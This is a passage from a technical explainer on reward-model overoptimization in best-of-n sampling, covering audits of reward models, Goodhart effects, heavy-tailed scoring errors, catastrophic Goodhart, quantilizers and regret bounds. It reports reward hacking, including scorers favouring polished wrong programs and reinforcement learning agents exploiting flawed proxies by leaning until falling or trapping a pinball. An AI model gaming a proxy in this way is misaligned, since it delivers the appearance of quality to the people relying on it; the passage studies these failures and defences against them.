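Only Eurus-RM-7B passed the researchers' strict statistical test for a rise followed by a fall. Its 95% interval for the loss ran from 1.8 to 10.0 points. For four of the others, the best budget was a single sample, so any selection made results worse on average. The audit tested so many pairs that the losses for Skywork and the smaller InternLM2 model could be due to chance.

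All six reward models were close to guessing, or worse, on ordinary pairs of programs, which is enough to explain why they failed without assuming a hidden defect among the top scores. At budgets up to 32, no scorer in this audit showed the more worrying pattern of ordering most pairs correctly and going badly wrong only at the very top.

Using a large reward model didn't prevent this either, since the Nemotron model has 340 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict the smooth gains that Gao and colleagues found, because they compared proxies that differed only in size. Reward models from different developers also differ in their training data and in what they were designed to score.

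The same reward model did well or badly depending on which model had written the programs. On programs by Llama 3 8B, the four top-scoring answers under Eurus-RM-7B were correct 13 points more often than average. On programs by Claude 3 Haiku, they were correct 13 points less often, and quality fell by 18 points between the peak and n = 32. The other five reward models also did well on programs by some models and badly on programs by others. A budget that is safe for a given reward model and task may therefore be unsafe with a different base policy.

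The wrong programs with top scores tended to look more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include a line of documentation. The audit didn't vary these features, so they may not have caused the high scores.

Differences in search budget and proxy strength help reconcile the audit with the gold-model curves. In the invented example above, quality is still rising at n = 32, so a test that stopped there would find no decline. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall partly because they used much larger budgets and partly because many of their proxies were very weak.

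### When the reward model can't see the question

Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with larger pools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Four reward models scored the answers, first with the question visible and then with only the answer. With the question visible, none of the four curves fell by clearly more than noise.

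The reward model from Tulu 3, an open family of models, was the only one of the four that failed when given just the answer. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64 and had fallen 6 points by n = 256. Further tests showed that the lack of a question to judge the answer against was not enough to explain this. Removing the question had also changed the layout of the input, so the answer appeared as if the user had written it. The researchers therefore restored the usual layout and either put "[Question omitted]" in the question's place or paired each answer with the wrong question.

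| What the Tulu 3 reward model saw | Pairs ordered correctly | Accuracy of its top 1% of answers, against the average (points) | Best n | Loss by n = 256, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only, in the user's place | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
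| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The reward model did almost as well with the placeholder as with the real question, so hiding the question doesn't explain the early peak. The change of layout probably played a large part. The peaks at 64 and 96 don't mean much, since the curves are nearly flat there and the later losses are within the noise.

In the last row, quality does not clearly fall, even though pairwise accuracy is only 3 points higher than in the failing condition. The two conditions differ in their highest-scoring answers, which were still slightly better than average in the last row but worse than average in the failing condition.

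A second reward model, Skywork's 4B, was much less fragile. Its curve kept rising to n = 256 whether it was given the question, no question or the placeholder. With the wrong question, the curve peaked at n = 8, but the decline after that could be noise. On GSM8K, a set of easier school mathematics problems, none of the four reward models' curves clearly fell, even when the models were given only the answer.

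### Pools of 10,000

A pool of 256 answers is still small if the worst errors are rare. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used an existing dataset with 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming, covering 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that answered it. They scored the answers with six reward models near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

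The results are less reassuring than the audit's. As n grew, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the pool rose quickly, but the accuracy of best-of-n often rose much more slowly, levelled off, or fell. Accuracy fell particularly often with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, one of the six. Correct answers scored higher on average across the settings examined, so the scorers did not fail at the basic task, but the scores of incorrect answers were often more spread out.

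The studies used different problems, reward models and base policies, so comparing them can't show that declines are rare up to a few hundred samples and common after that. One of the base policies in Yano and colleagues' curves is Pythia-12B, a weak model that gets most competition problems wrong. When very few of the sampled answers are correct, the selector has far more chances to pick a wrong answer with a high score. Yano and colleagues also present only a few representative curves, so there is no overall rate to compare with the audit's 6 in 65.

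### Budgets larger than the pool

A pool of K samples cannot show how best-of-n performs when n is larger than K. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to K samples, there is another possible curve that matches it arbitrarily closely up to K and then declines until best-of-n is no better than picking at random.

Even an audit with hundreds of prompts can miss such a fall. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to a kind of wrong answer that the base policy produces once in 1,000 samples, and that the selected answer is otherwise correct 70% of the time. About 16 of 500 pools of 32 samples would contain such an answer, lowering measured accuracy by about 2 points. In the audit, the interval around the loss for Eurus-RM-7B extended 4 points on each side, so a test of that precision could easily miss the drop. With 1,000 samples per prompt, accuracy would fall to about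 26%.

Having 10,000 answers per problem raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Yano and colleagues averaged over 1,000 simulated draws for each n, but every draw for a problem came from the same 10,000 answers. At the largest budgets, nearly all the draws return one of the same few top-scoring answers, so the simulation gives little evidence of what a fresh pool would contain.

The alternative is to fit a formula and extrapolate. Gao and colleagues did this successfully over a sixtyfold increase in n, but their proxies had all learned from the same gold model. The formula also assumes that errors that bend the curve at large n already bend it slightly at small n. The one-in-a-thousand error above would barely show up in the data used for the fit.

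## How scoring errors decide whether quality rises, levels off or falls

A formula fitted to small budgets can miss errors that matter only at large ones. Another approach is to assume a pattern of scoring errors and work out how it affects the quality of the answers best-of-n selects. The simplest assumption is that the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, so a bad answer is as likely to be scored too high as a good one.

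### Disappointment without decline

If quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variances, the regressional Goodhart formula implies that half of an answer's apparent lead over the average is real. The table applies this to best-of-n with both means set to 0 and both variances set to 1.

| Samples n | Winner's mean score | Winner's mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
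| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The score overstates the winner's quality by more and more as n grows. But quality never stops rising, so more samples always help.

Decision analysts call this gap the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, an analyst compares three projects whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen project will fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This shortfall is smaller when the projects' true values are further apart. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler replaced some of their simulated figures, but this pattern remained.

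To avoid the disappointment, Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the average when values and errors are normally distributed. If the scores in best-of-n are all equally noisy, this adjustment keeps the candidates in the same order, so it predicts the winner's quality more accurately but doesn't change which answer wins. It could change the winner only if some scores were noisier than others.

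Under these normal assumptions, quality also rises almost linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence. The winner's lead in score, measured in standard deviations, is 1.29d at n = 4 and 1.33d at n = 1,000. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, R = d(α − βd), a straight line means that β is zero. They therefore attribute the gap between α and the proxy score's steeper slope to regressional Goodhart, and β, which bends the curve downward, mostly to extremal Goodhart. Since their gold scores did fall, normal independent noise can't be the whole explanation.

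### What an extreme score reveals

Gui and colleagues kept the noise independent but changed its shape. They also assumed that quality has a maximum, as it does when answers are simply correct (1) or incorrect (0). If an answer scores 5, either it is correct and the error was 4, or it is incorrect and the error was 5. The score is good evidence of correctness only if an error of 5 is much rarer than an error of 4. In general, writing p for the density of the noise,

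$$\text{odds of correct, given } s = \text{base odds} \times \frac{p(s-1)}{p(s)}$$

The next table gives the resulting chance that an answer is correct when the base policy is right half the time. It compares three distributions with scale 1: a normal, a Laplace (whose tails shrink exponentially) and a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (which has heavy tails).

| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student's t noise |
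|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

With normal noise, each extra unit of error reduces the probability density by a larger factor than the last. An incorrect answer needs a much rarer error than a correct one to reach an extreme score, so an answer with such a score is almost certainly correct. With Laplace noise, each extra unit of error divides the density by the same factor (here e, about 2.7), so above 1, a higher score is no stronger evidence that the answer is correct. With Student's t noise, an error of 30 is almost as likely as an error of 29, so a score of 30 gives almost no information about whether the answer is correct.

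Gui and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Let λ be the price of one more unit of error at extreme scores, that is, how fast the logarithm of the noise density falls. As n grows, the average quality of the selected answer approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,e^{\lambda R}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}]}$$

where R is the quality of a random answer from the base policy. If λ grows without limit, as with normal noise, selection approaches the best possible quality. If λ settles at a positive number, quality levels off somewhere between the average and the best. If λ falls to zero, quality returns to the base policy's average, and all the benefit of selection disappears. The plateau can be low: with a base accuracy of 10% and λ = 1, accuracy never gets above about 23%.

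Quality can approach these limits slowly. For the Student's t noise in the table, accuracy peaks at 11 samples, then falls to about 66% at 100 samples, 58% at 1,000 and 52% at 100,000. The peak comes later when the tails are lighter. With 5 degrees of freedom, it comes at 22 to 24 samples. With 30 degrees of freedom, simulated quality was still rising at 512 samples, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to the average.

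A more accurate scorer also delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with the heaviest-tailed noise they tried, Gui and colleagues raised the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95. Quality then peaked at 32 samples instead of 12, and the fall by n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. Even if only a tiny fraction of errors are heavy-tailed, quality eventually falls, because nearly every answer with an extreme score has one of those errors.

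### The best correct answer against the best incorrect one

Yano and colleagues approach the same problem by comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers. When answers are either correct or incorrect, best-of-n succeeds exactly when the top-scoring correct answer beats the top-scoring incorrect one. With base accuracy p, a pool of n answers contains about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones.

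At small n, the contest depends on ordinary comparisons. Going from one sample to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect answer more than half the time. At large n, it depends on which group has the heavier upper tail. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the means (μc for correct answers, μw for incorrect ones) settle the start, and the standard deviations (σc and σw) settle the end. That gives four patterns, leaving out ties:

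| Higher mean score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls towards 0% |

The second row is the one that Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. To estimate where the contest turns, they use the fact that the largest of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting the two maxima equal gives a crossover that depends only on g, the gap between the means divided by the gap between the spreads:

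$$n^* = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

If the means differ by 1, the crossover comes at about 7 samples when the spread gap is 0.5, about 260 when it is 0.3, about 270,000 when it is 0.2, and about 5 × 10²¹ when it is 0.1. Nobody will ever draw that many samples, so a scorer can belong to the second row and never show a decline in practice.

Yano and colleagues found that n* matched the best budget well in their simulations, but they describe it as a rough crossover and not the exact optimum. The difference can be large. Take spreads of 1 and 1.3, a mean gap of 1, and a base policy that is right half the time. Direct calculation puts the peak at about 15 samples, with 71% accuracy. At 260 samples, where the formula puts the crossover, accuracy is already down to about 64%, and it takes roughly 3,000 samples to fall back to 50%. The formula leaves out base accuracy,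 and √(2 log n) overstates the size of normal maxima at these budgets. It is better for telling whether a fall is near or astronomically far away than for choosing n. (Yano and colleagues also build an early-stopping rule on it.)

### When bad answers have noisier scores

In the second row, accuracy ends at zero, which is worse than picking at random. Independent noise can't cause this, however heavy its tails. Raising an answer's quality raises its score by the same amount without changing the noise, so a better answer always has at least as good a chance of being picked as a worse one. Accuracy can fall below the random-pick average only if the scorer's errors depend on quality.

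Gui and colleagues prove a matching result for answers with many levels of quality. In their model, the scoring noise is normal and its standard deviation varies with quality, but its mean is always zero, so the scorer is unbiased at every level. As n grows, the selected answer's quality approaches whichever level has the noisiest scores. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking an answer at random.

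This happens because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Suppose correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. A score of 10 is 9 standard deviations above the mean for a correct answer but only 7.7 for an incorrect one. As scores get more extreme, the 1-point difference in averages matters less and the difference in spread matters more. This is the same case as Yano and colleagues' second row, and accuracy goes to zero in both analyses.

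In Gui and colleagues' simulations, the noise in the scores was about seven times as wide for the worst answers as for the best. When the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, quality peaked at 4 samples and then fell by 1.94 standard deviations by n = 512. The best possible answer was 1.73 standard deviations above average, so a fall that large left the selected answers worse, on average, than answers picked at random. At a correlation of 0.8, the scorer put 83% of ordinary pairs in the right order, but quality still fell after 32 samples. When the researchers reversed the pattern and made the noise widest for the best answers, quality kept rising through 512 samples.

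### Catastrophic Goodhart

Heavy tails can harm other methods more than they harm best-of-n. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence, which developers use to keep a trained model close to the base policy. They prove that if the base policy's scores have heavy tails and a finite average, policies exist with arbitrarily high average scores and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality has light tails, such policies are no better than the base policy, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

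The proof uses a policy that changes only how often extreme scores occur. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so the original policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that does so 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the original, raises the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If the threshold is a million and the new policy exceeds it once in 100,000 answers, the gain is the same but the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, raising the average by about 10 in this way requires about 10 nats wherever the threshold is, because extreme scores are much rarer under the original policy.

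Best-of-n can't make this move with a small KL divergence, since n samples multiply an answer's probability by at most n. Turning a one-in-a-billion event into a 1% event takes about ten million samples and a KL divergence of about 15 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if tails shrink at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive θ, best-of-n raises the score by at most the order of $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Best-of-n therefore avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart under this condition, which covers some heavy tails but not those that shrink like 1/t³. The bound limits the gain in score and not the loss of quality, so the benefit of selection can still disappear.

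Kwa and colleagues prove a second pair of theorems about keeping only answers that score above a threshold, which is closer to what best-of-n does. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, expected quality returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. The two papers therefore agree on what independent errors do at the extremes, although only one assumes that quality has a maximum.

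Kwa and colleagues then checked the tails of real reward models' score distributions. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. The scores that a smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave to 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

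Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an automated search for texts that Starling would score highly. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. Llama would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 while adding over 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama, so this text could not produce the kind of exploit in the theorem. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both reward models were small, so heavier tails may exist elsewhere.

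### Which assumption reward models break

If scoring errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors aren't independent. An answer with a very large error may get it from features that people dislike, so larger errors would go with lower quality. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors, which their own measurements on open models can't rule out.

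It isn't enough for a scorer to be right on average at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the score is exact except for answers within 1 point of average, which get unbiased normal noise with standard deviation 2. Expected quality is about 0.9 at a score of 2 but only 0.3 at a score of 4, because a lucky mediocre answer is a far more likely source of a 4 than a truly exceptional one. (The paper gives 0 as the limit for extreme scores. The limit is actually 1, since the best of the noisy answers need slightly less luck, but quality still doesn't grow without limit as it would with independent noise.)

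The strongest evidence against independence comes from the audit's Python task. With Starling-RM-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-4-340B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 8 to 17 percentage points less often than a random one, a loss too large to attribute to chance. Independent noise with any distribution would have left selection at least as good as a random pick. These models also did worse than guessing on ordinary pairs, so they fit the fourth row of the table of patterns, where incorrect answers lead from the start.

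Yano and colleagues found that the case in the second row was far more common on mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases, and in 71% of all cases the incorrect answers also had the wider spread. The crossover formula helps explain why this doesn't always ruin selection. The table gives figures for three reward models scoring Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics problems, with n* calculated from the published means and variances.

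| Reward model | Mean score, correct / incorrect | Spread, correct / incorrect | Crossover n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | −5.4 / −7.3 | 1.9 / 2.6 | about 40 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 / −6.1 | 6.5 / 6.9 | above 10³⁰ |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 5.3 / 1.2 | 4.1 / 3.9 | none |

RAMO is also the reward model with which accuracy fell particularly often. The match is encouraging, but these figures summarize a whole dataset, and individual problems vary a lot. With Skywork's Qwen3-8B model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192, but it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems where Yano and colleagues saw reward hacking.

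The assumption of a normal curve is doubtful. For the same Qwen3-8B model, the scores of incorrect answers passed a test of normality on only about 9% of the Pythia problems, and skewed distributions fitted better. A small error in the assumed shape of the tail can move the crossover by many orders of magnitude.

Uneven noise may also explain the downward bend that Gao and colleagues' β measures. They attributed the bend mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, but they didn't test this. A scorer that is less consistent on bad answers than on good ones produces a similar bend, even if all the answers resemble the training data.

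The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving even when scores have heavy tails, as long as the scores of correct answers have the heavier tail. In the audit, the overall spread of the top scores was a poor predictor of trouble. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting how quickly the number of known incorrect answers falls as the score rises, which would show whether independent errors have light, exponential or heavy tails. They didn't try this in the audit, where 32 answers per prompt were too few to trace the tail.

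## Limits on the harm a given number of samples can do

Developers rarely know what pattern a scorer's errors follow, so they often can't say where quality will peak. But whatever the pattern, best-of-n is at most n times as likely as the base policy to do something harmful.

### The n-fold cost bound

Let c(y) be any cost of an answer y that is never negative, such as the damage it does. Best-of-n multiplies the base probability P(y) of each answer by at most n, so the average cost of the selected answers satisfies

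$$\sum_y P_n(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\sum_y n\,P(y)\,c(y)\;=\;n\times(\text{average cost under the base policy})$$

The winner is one of the n candidates, so its harm can't exceed the total harm of all n. That total is on average n times the harm of one answer, so the winner's expected harm is at most n times that of a single answer. This argument doesn't depend on the score, so the bound holds even if an attacker designed the scorer.

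Suppose the base policy writes a disastrous answer, such as a command that deletes a company's records, once in a million tries. With n = 100, best-of-n returns a disaster at most once in 10,000 tries. If the scorer ranks disasters above everything else, best-of-100 returns one whenever the pool contains one. That happens with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100}\approx 0.000099995$$

which is almost exactly the limit. If the score has nothing to do with whether an answer is disastrous, the rate stays at one in a million. If disasters score below the median, best-of-100 practically never returns one.

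The protection weakens as the budget grows. With a million samples, the limit is 100%, and the actual rate could be as high as 63%.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, built a decision rule around this kind of limit in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. Taylor wanted to avoid edge instantiation, such as an AI system causing a crash by maximizing its stock market winnings.

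A quantilizer needs a proxy score and a base distribution D over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of D's probability, and picks at random from what it kept:

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is below it}\end{cases}$$

An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over. With q = 1 the quantilizer simply imitates D. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that D ever takes. (One critic regards it as just a maximizer with few bits of choice.)

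If the ten answers about autumn leaves are equally likely, the quantilizer with q = 0.3 returns answers 9, 2 and 7 with probability 1/3 each, for an average true quality of 6.3. With q = 0.25, it returns answers 9 and 2 with probability 0.4 each and answer 7 with probability 0.2, for an average of 5.8. With q = 0.1, it always returns answer 9, whose true quality is 2.

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions drawn from D makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D. The average of any non-negative measure of harm is therefore at most 1/q times its average under D. MIRI gives the examples of picking from the top 10%, which does at most 10 times as much harm on average as D, and from the top 1%, which does at most 100 times as much.

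Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee has a higher average score than a quantilizer. Suppose the designers believe that D's average cost is tolerable but don't know which actions carry the cost. They want a rule whose average cost is at most 1/q times D's for every possible cost function. If a rule chooses some action a with probability greater than D(a)/q, it breaks this limit for a cost function that is zero everywhere except at a. The rule must therefore cap each action's probability at D(a)/q. Under those caps, a quantilizer gets the highest average score because it fills the top-scoring action to its cap, then the next one, until the probabilities add up to 1.

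Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains why the alternative of maximizing a weighted sum of the proxy score and similarity to human behaviour can fail badly. If there is a continuum of actions, D gives each action probability zero, so a rule that picks a single action has no cap on its losses, however human-like the action looks.

The choice of q is a trade-off. Carey writes true performance as the proxy score U plus a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than −k under D, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

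$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and hidden harm averages 0.005, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q. It peaks at 0.9 when q = 0.1. It is only 0.495 for pure imitation (q = 1) and about zero at q = 0.005.

### Objections to quantilizers

The most obvious objection is that a quantilizer's safety depends on D. One of MIRI's examples is a system that "cures" cancer by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if D gives such plans very little probability. The same goes for building a maximizer and handing the task over to it, which is an effective way to reach a target but improbable under D. But if D gives disastrous actions a probability of 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might take one every time.

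The entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. This seems less true of language models, since the base policy supplies a distribution that anyone can sample from. It is harder to know that the distribution is safe. To be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one in a million, testers would have to inspect about 3 million independent outputs and find no disasters. Even that wouldn't establish the disaster rate in actual use if the model behaved differently during testing.

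Another problem arises when ordinary actions already have large effects. Suppose half of D's actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. These effects cancel on average, so imitating D looks harmless. If the harmful actions score higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only those and does 1,000 units of harm every time. This doesn't violate the bound on expected harm, because the harm alone averages 500 under D and has only doubled, but the quantilizer no longer takes the good actions that offset it.

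Carey shows that if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of D has any guarantee. If the harm has a known maximum but the hidden benefit has none, the best guarantee comes from either full maximization or imitation, never from a quantilizer in between.

Taylor's paper also shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes any single choice at most twice as likely, but over 20 separate choices it can make a particular sequence up to 2^20 (over a million) times as likely. If the harms from each choice simply add up, the total still at most doubles. It can grow much more when the harm depends on the combination of choices, as when 20 innocent-looking edits to a program together open a security hole. Picking once among complete sequences keeps the factor at 2. The same arithmetic applies to using best-of-2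 at every step of a task.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy had a known flaw. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to stay upright and travel forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. A reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely.

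The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true performance in all three tasks. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on pinball and on the third task, in which a car had to climb a hill. Pinball was the only task that satisfied the assumptions of Taylor's guarantee, so the theory did not predict well where quantilizing would help. This is weak evidence either way, because there were five training runs per setting and the networks only approximate a true quantilizer.

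### Best-of-n beside a quantilizer

Best-of-n and a quantilizer with q = 1/n can each make an answer at most n times as likely. The quantilizer makes every answer above its cutoff n times as likely, while best-of-n reaches that factor only at the very top and still returns some answers from below that cutoff. The table shows how much more likely each method makes a rare disaster, depending on where the disaster ranks by proxy score.

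| Score percentile of the disaster | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Very top | 100 times | 100 times |
| 99.5 | 61 times | 100 times |
| 98 | 14 times | never returned |
| 95 | 0.6 times | never returned |

The quantilizer gets a higher average proxy score for the same cap, as Taylor's theorem implies. Its average score percentile is 0.995, against 0.990 for best-of-100. A quantilizer that matches best-of-100's average needs a cap of only about 50, so by this measure best-of-100 has twice the worst-case risk.

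A higher proxy score doesn't always mean higher quality, though. In the earlier example where the top 5% of answers are worthless, a quantilizer with q = 1/4 has an average quality of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for best-of-4. With q = 1/16, the quantilizer averages only 0.19, compared with 0.39 for best-of-16, because it takes 80% of its answers from the worthless group, while best-of-16 takes 56%. A quantilizer limits harm from errors that are rare under the base policy, but it offers no particular protection when those errors occupy the top of the ranking.

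Using spare compute to raise n also raises best-of-n's cap. But a quantilizer can draw 10,000 answers and pick at random from the top 100, and its cap stays at 100.

### Coverage and the cost of errors

The n-fold bound limits the harm from extra samples but doesn't account for their benefit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) covers both in one inequality. It bounds the regret, which is how far best-of-n's average true quality falls short of that of some better policy π*.

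The regret depends partly on how often the base policy π writes the kind of answers that π* writes. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient, the average density ratio over π*'s own answers:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

If 10% of the base policy's answers are excellent and π* writes only those, in the same proportions, it writes each of them 10 times as often as the base policy does, so C = 10. A few rare answers can raise C by a similar amount. If π* otherwise matches the base policy but writes one particular text 1% of the time instead of once in 100,000, C is about 11.

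The regret also depends on the scorer's mean squared error ε², averaged over the base policy's answers. With scores and true quality both between 0 and R, and n large enough compared with C, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The part that falls as 1/n reflects the chance that the pool contains no answers comparable to those from π*. The part that grows with n comes from the n-fold bound. Squared error is non-negative, so its average over the selected answers is at most nε², and the average size of the error is at most ε√n.

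Take C = 10, R = 1 and a root-mean-square error of ε = 0.01, and ignore the constant.

| Samples n | Missing good answers | Scoring errors | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 280 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two parts are equal near n = 280. Their sum is lowest near n = 440, but only slightly lower than at 280. At 10,000 samples, the bound allows best-of-n to lose everything, even though the scorer is typically off by only 0.01 on ordinary answers.

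For any n, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which regret is of the order of √(nε²), up to logarithmic factors, so the bound isn't just the result of a loose proof. They also show that best-of-n can't guarantee regret below the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whatever the choice of n. No method can guarantee regret below the order of √(Cε²), and another selection rule in the paper attains this limit. Reducing the scorer's error to a tenth therefore improves the best possible guarantee tenfold, but improves the guarantee for tuned best-of-n less than fivefold.

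Best-of-n does much better when π* has no extreme density ratios. If every ratio is at most 10, as in the example of the excellent 10%, the chance of missing good answers falls roughly as $e^{-n/10}$. About 46 samples are enough, and the bound on regret drops to about 0.08. Best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the floor in such cases.

### The case for judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block think squared error is the wrong way to grade a scorer for best-of-n, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer wins. In open-ended tasks, people also usually supply only comparisons, so there may be no true number for the scores to match. They instead use the pairwise error ε_pw, the share of random pairs of base-policy answers that the scorer ranks differently from true quality. A pair counts as half an error if it is tied in score or in true quality but not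 both. They measure success by win rate against the base policy.

Up to constants, their bound on the shortfall in win rate is

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}}\;+\;\sum_y\max\bigl(\pi^*(y)-M\,\pi(y),\,0\bigr),\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}$$

The sum is the part of π*'s probability that exceeds M times the base probability. For the policy that writes only the excellent 10%, it is zero once M reaches 10. Sriraman and Block prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can guarantee a much smaller shortfall, so best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

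The disagreement with Huang and colleagues arises because the two papers measure loss differently. Huang and colleagues' hard cases involve rare answers with large differences in quality, which can greatly lower an average. They barely affect win rate, because an answer that loses a comparison by a huge margin counts the same as one that loses narrowly.

Win rate seems a sensible measure of everyday helpfulness, so the result supports using best-of-n for that. It doesn't show that best-of-n is safe from catastrophes, because a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 answers lowers the win rate by at most 0.0001, however terrible it is. The n-fold cost bound is the relevant result for catastrophes.

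Optimal tuning does not remove overoptimization either. The error part of the bound comes from the same cap on density ratios and still grows with n. Sriraman and Block propose a quantilizer-like variant to stop this growth. The error part increases further, by up to the opponent's largest density ratio, when the opponent is stronger than the base policy.

### Reading a worst-case bound

A worst-case bound can rule outcomes out. The n-fold cost bound, for instance, caps the disaster rate for any reward model. But such a bound doesn't predict what will happen below the cap, including where quality peaks.

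One reason is that the worst-case scorer is different for each n. Suppose scorer A overrates 1 answer in 100 by 0.1, and scorer B overrates 1 in 10,000 by 1. Both have a root-mean-square error of 0.01. If all the other answers are almost perfect and correctly scored, and the overrated ones outscore them, the average loss of quality is as follows.

| Samples n | Loss with scorer A | Loss with scorer B | Worst-case bound √(nε²) |
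|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
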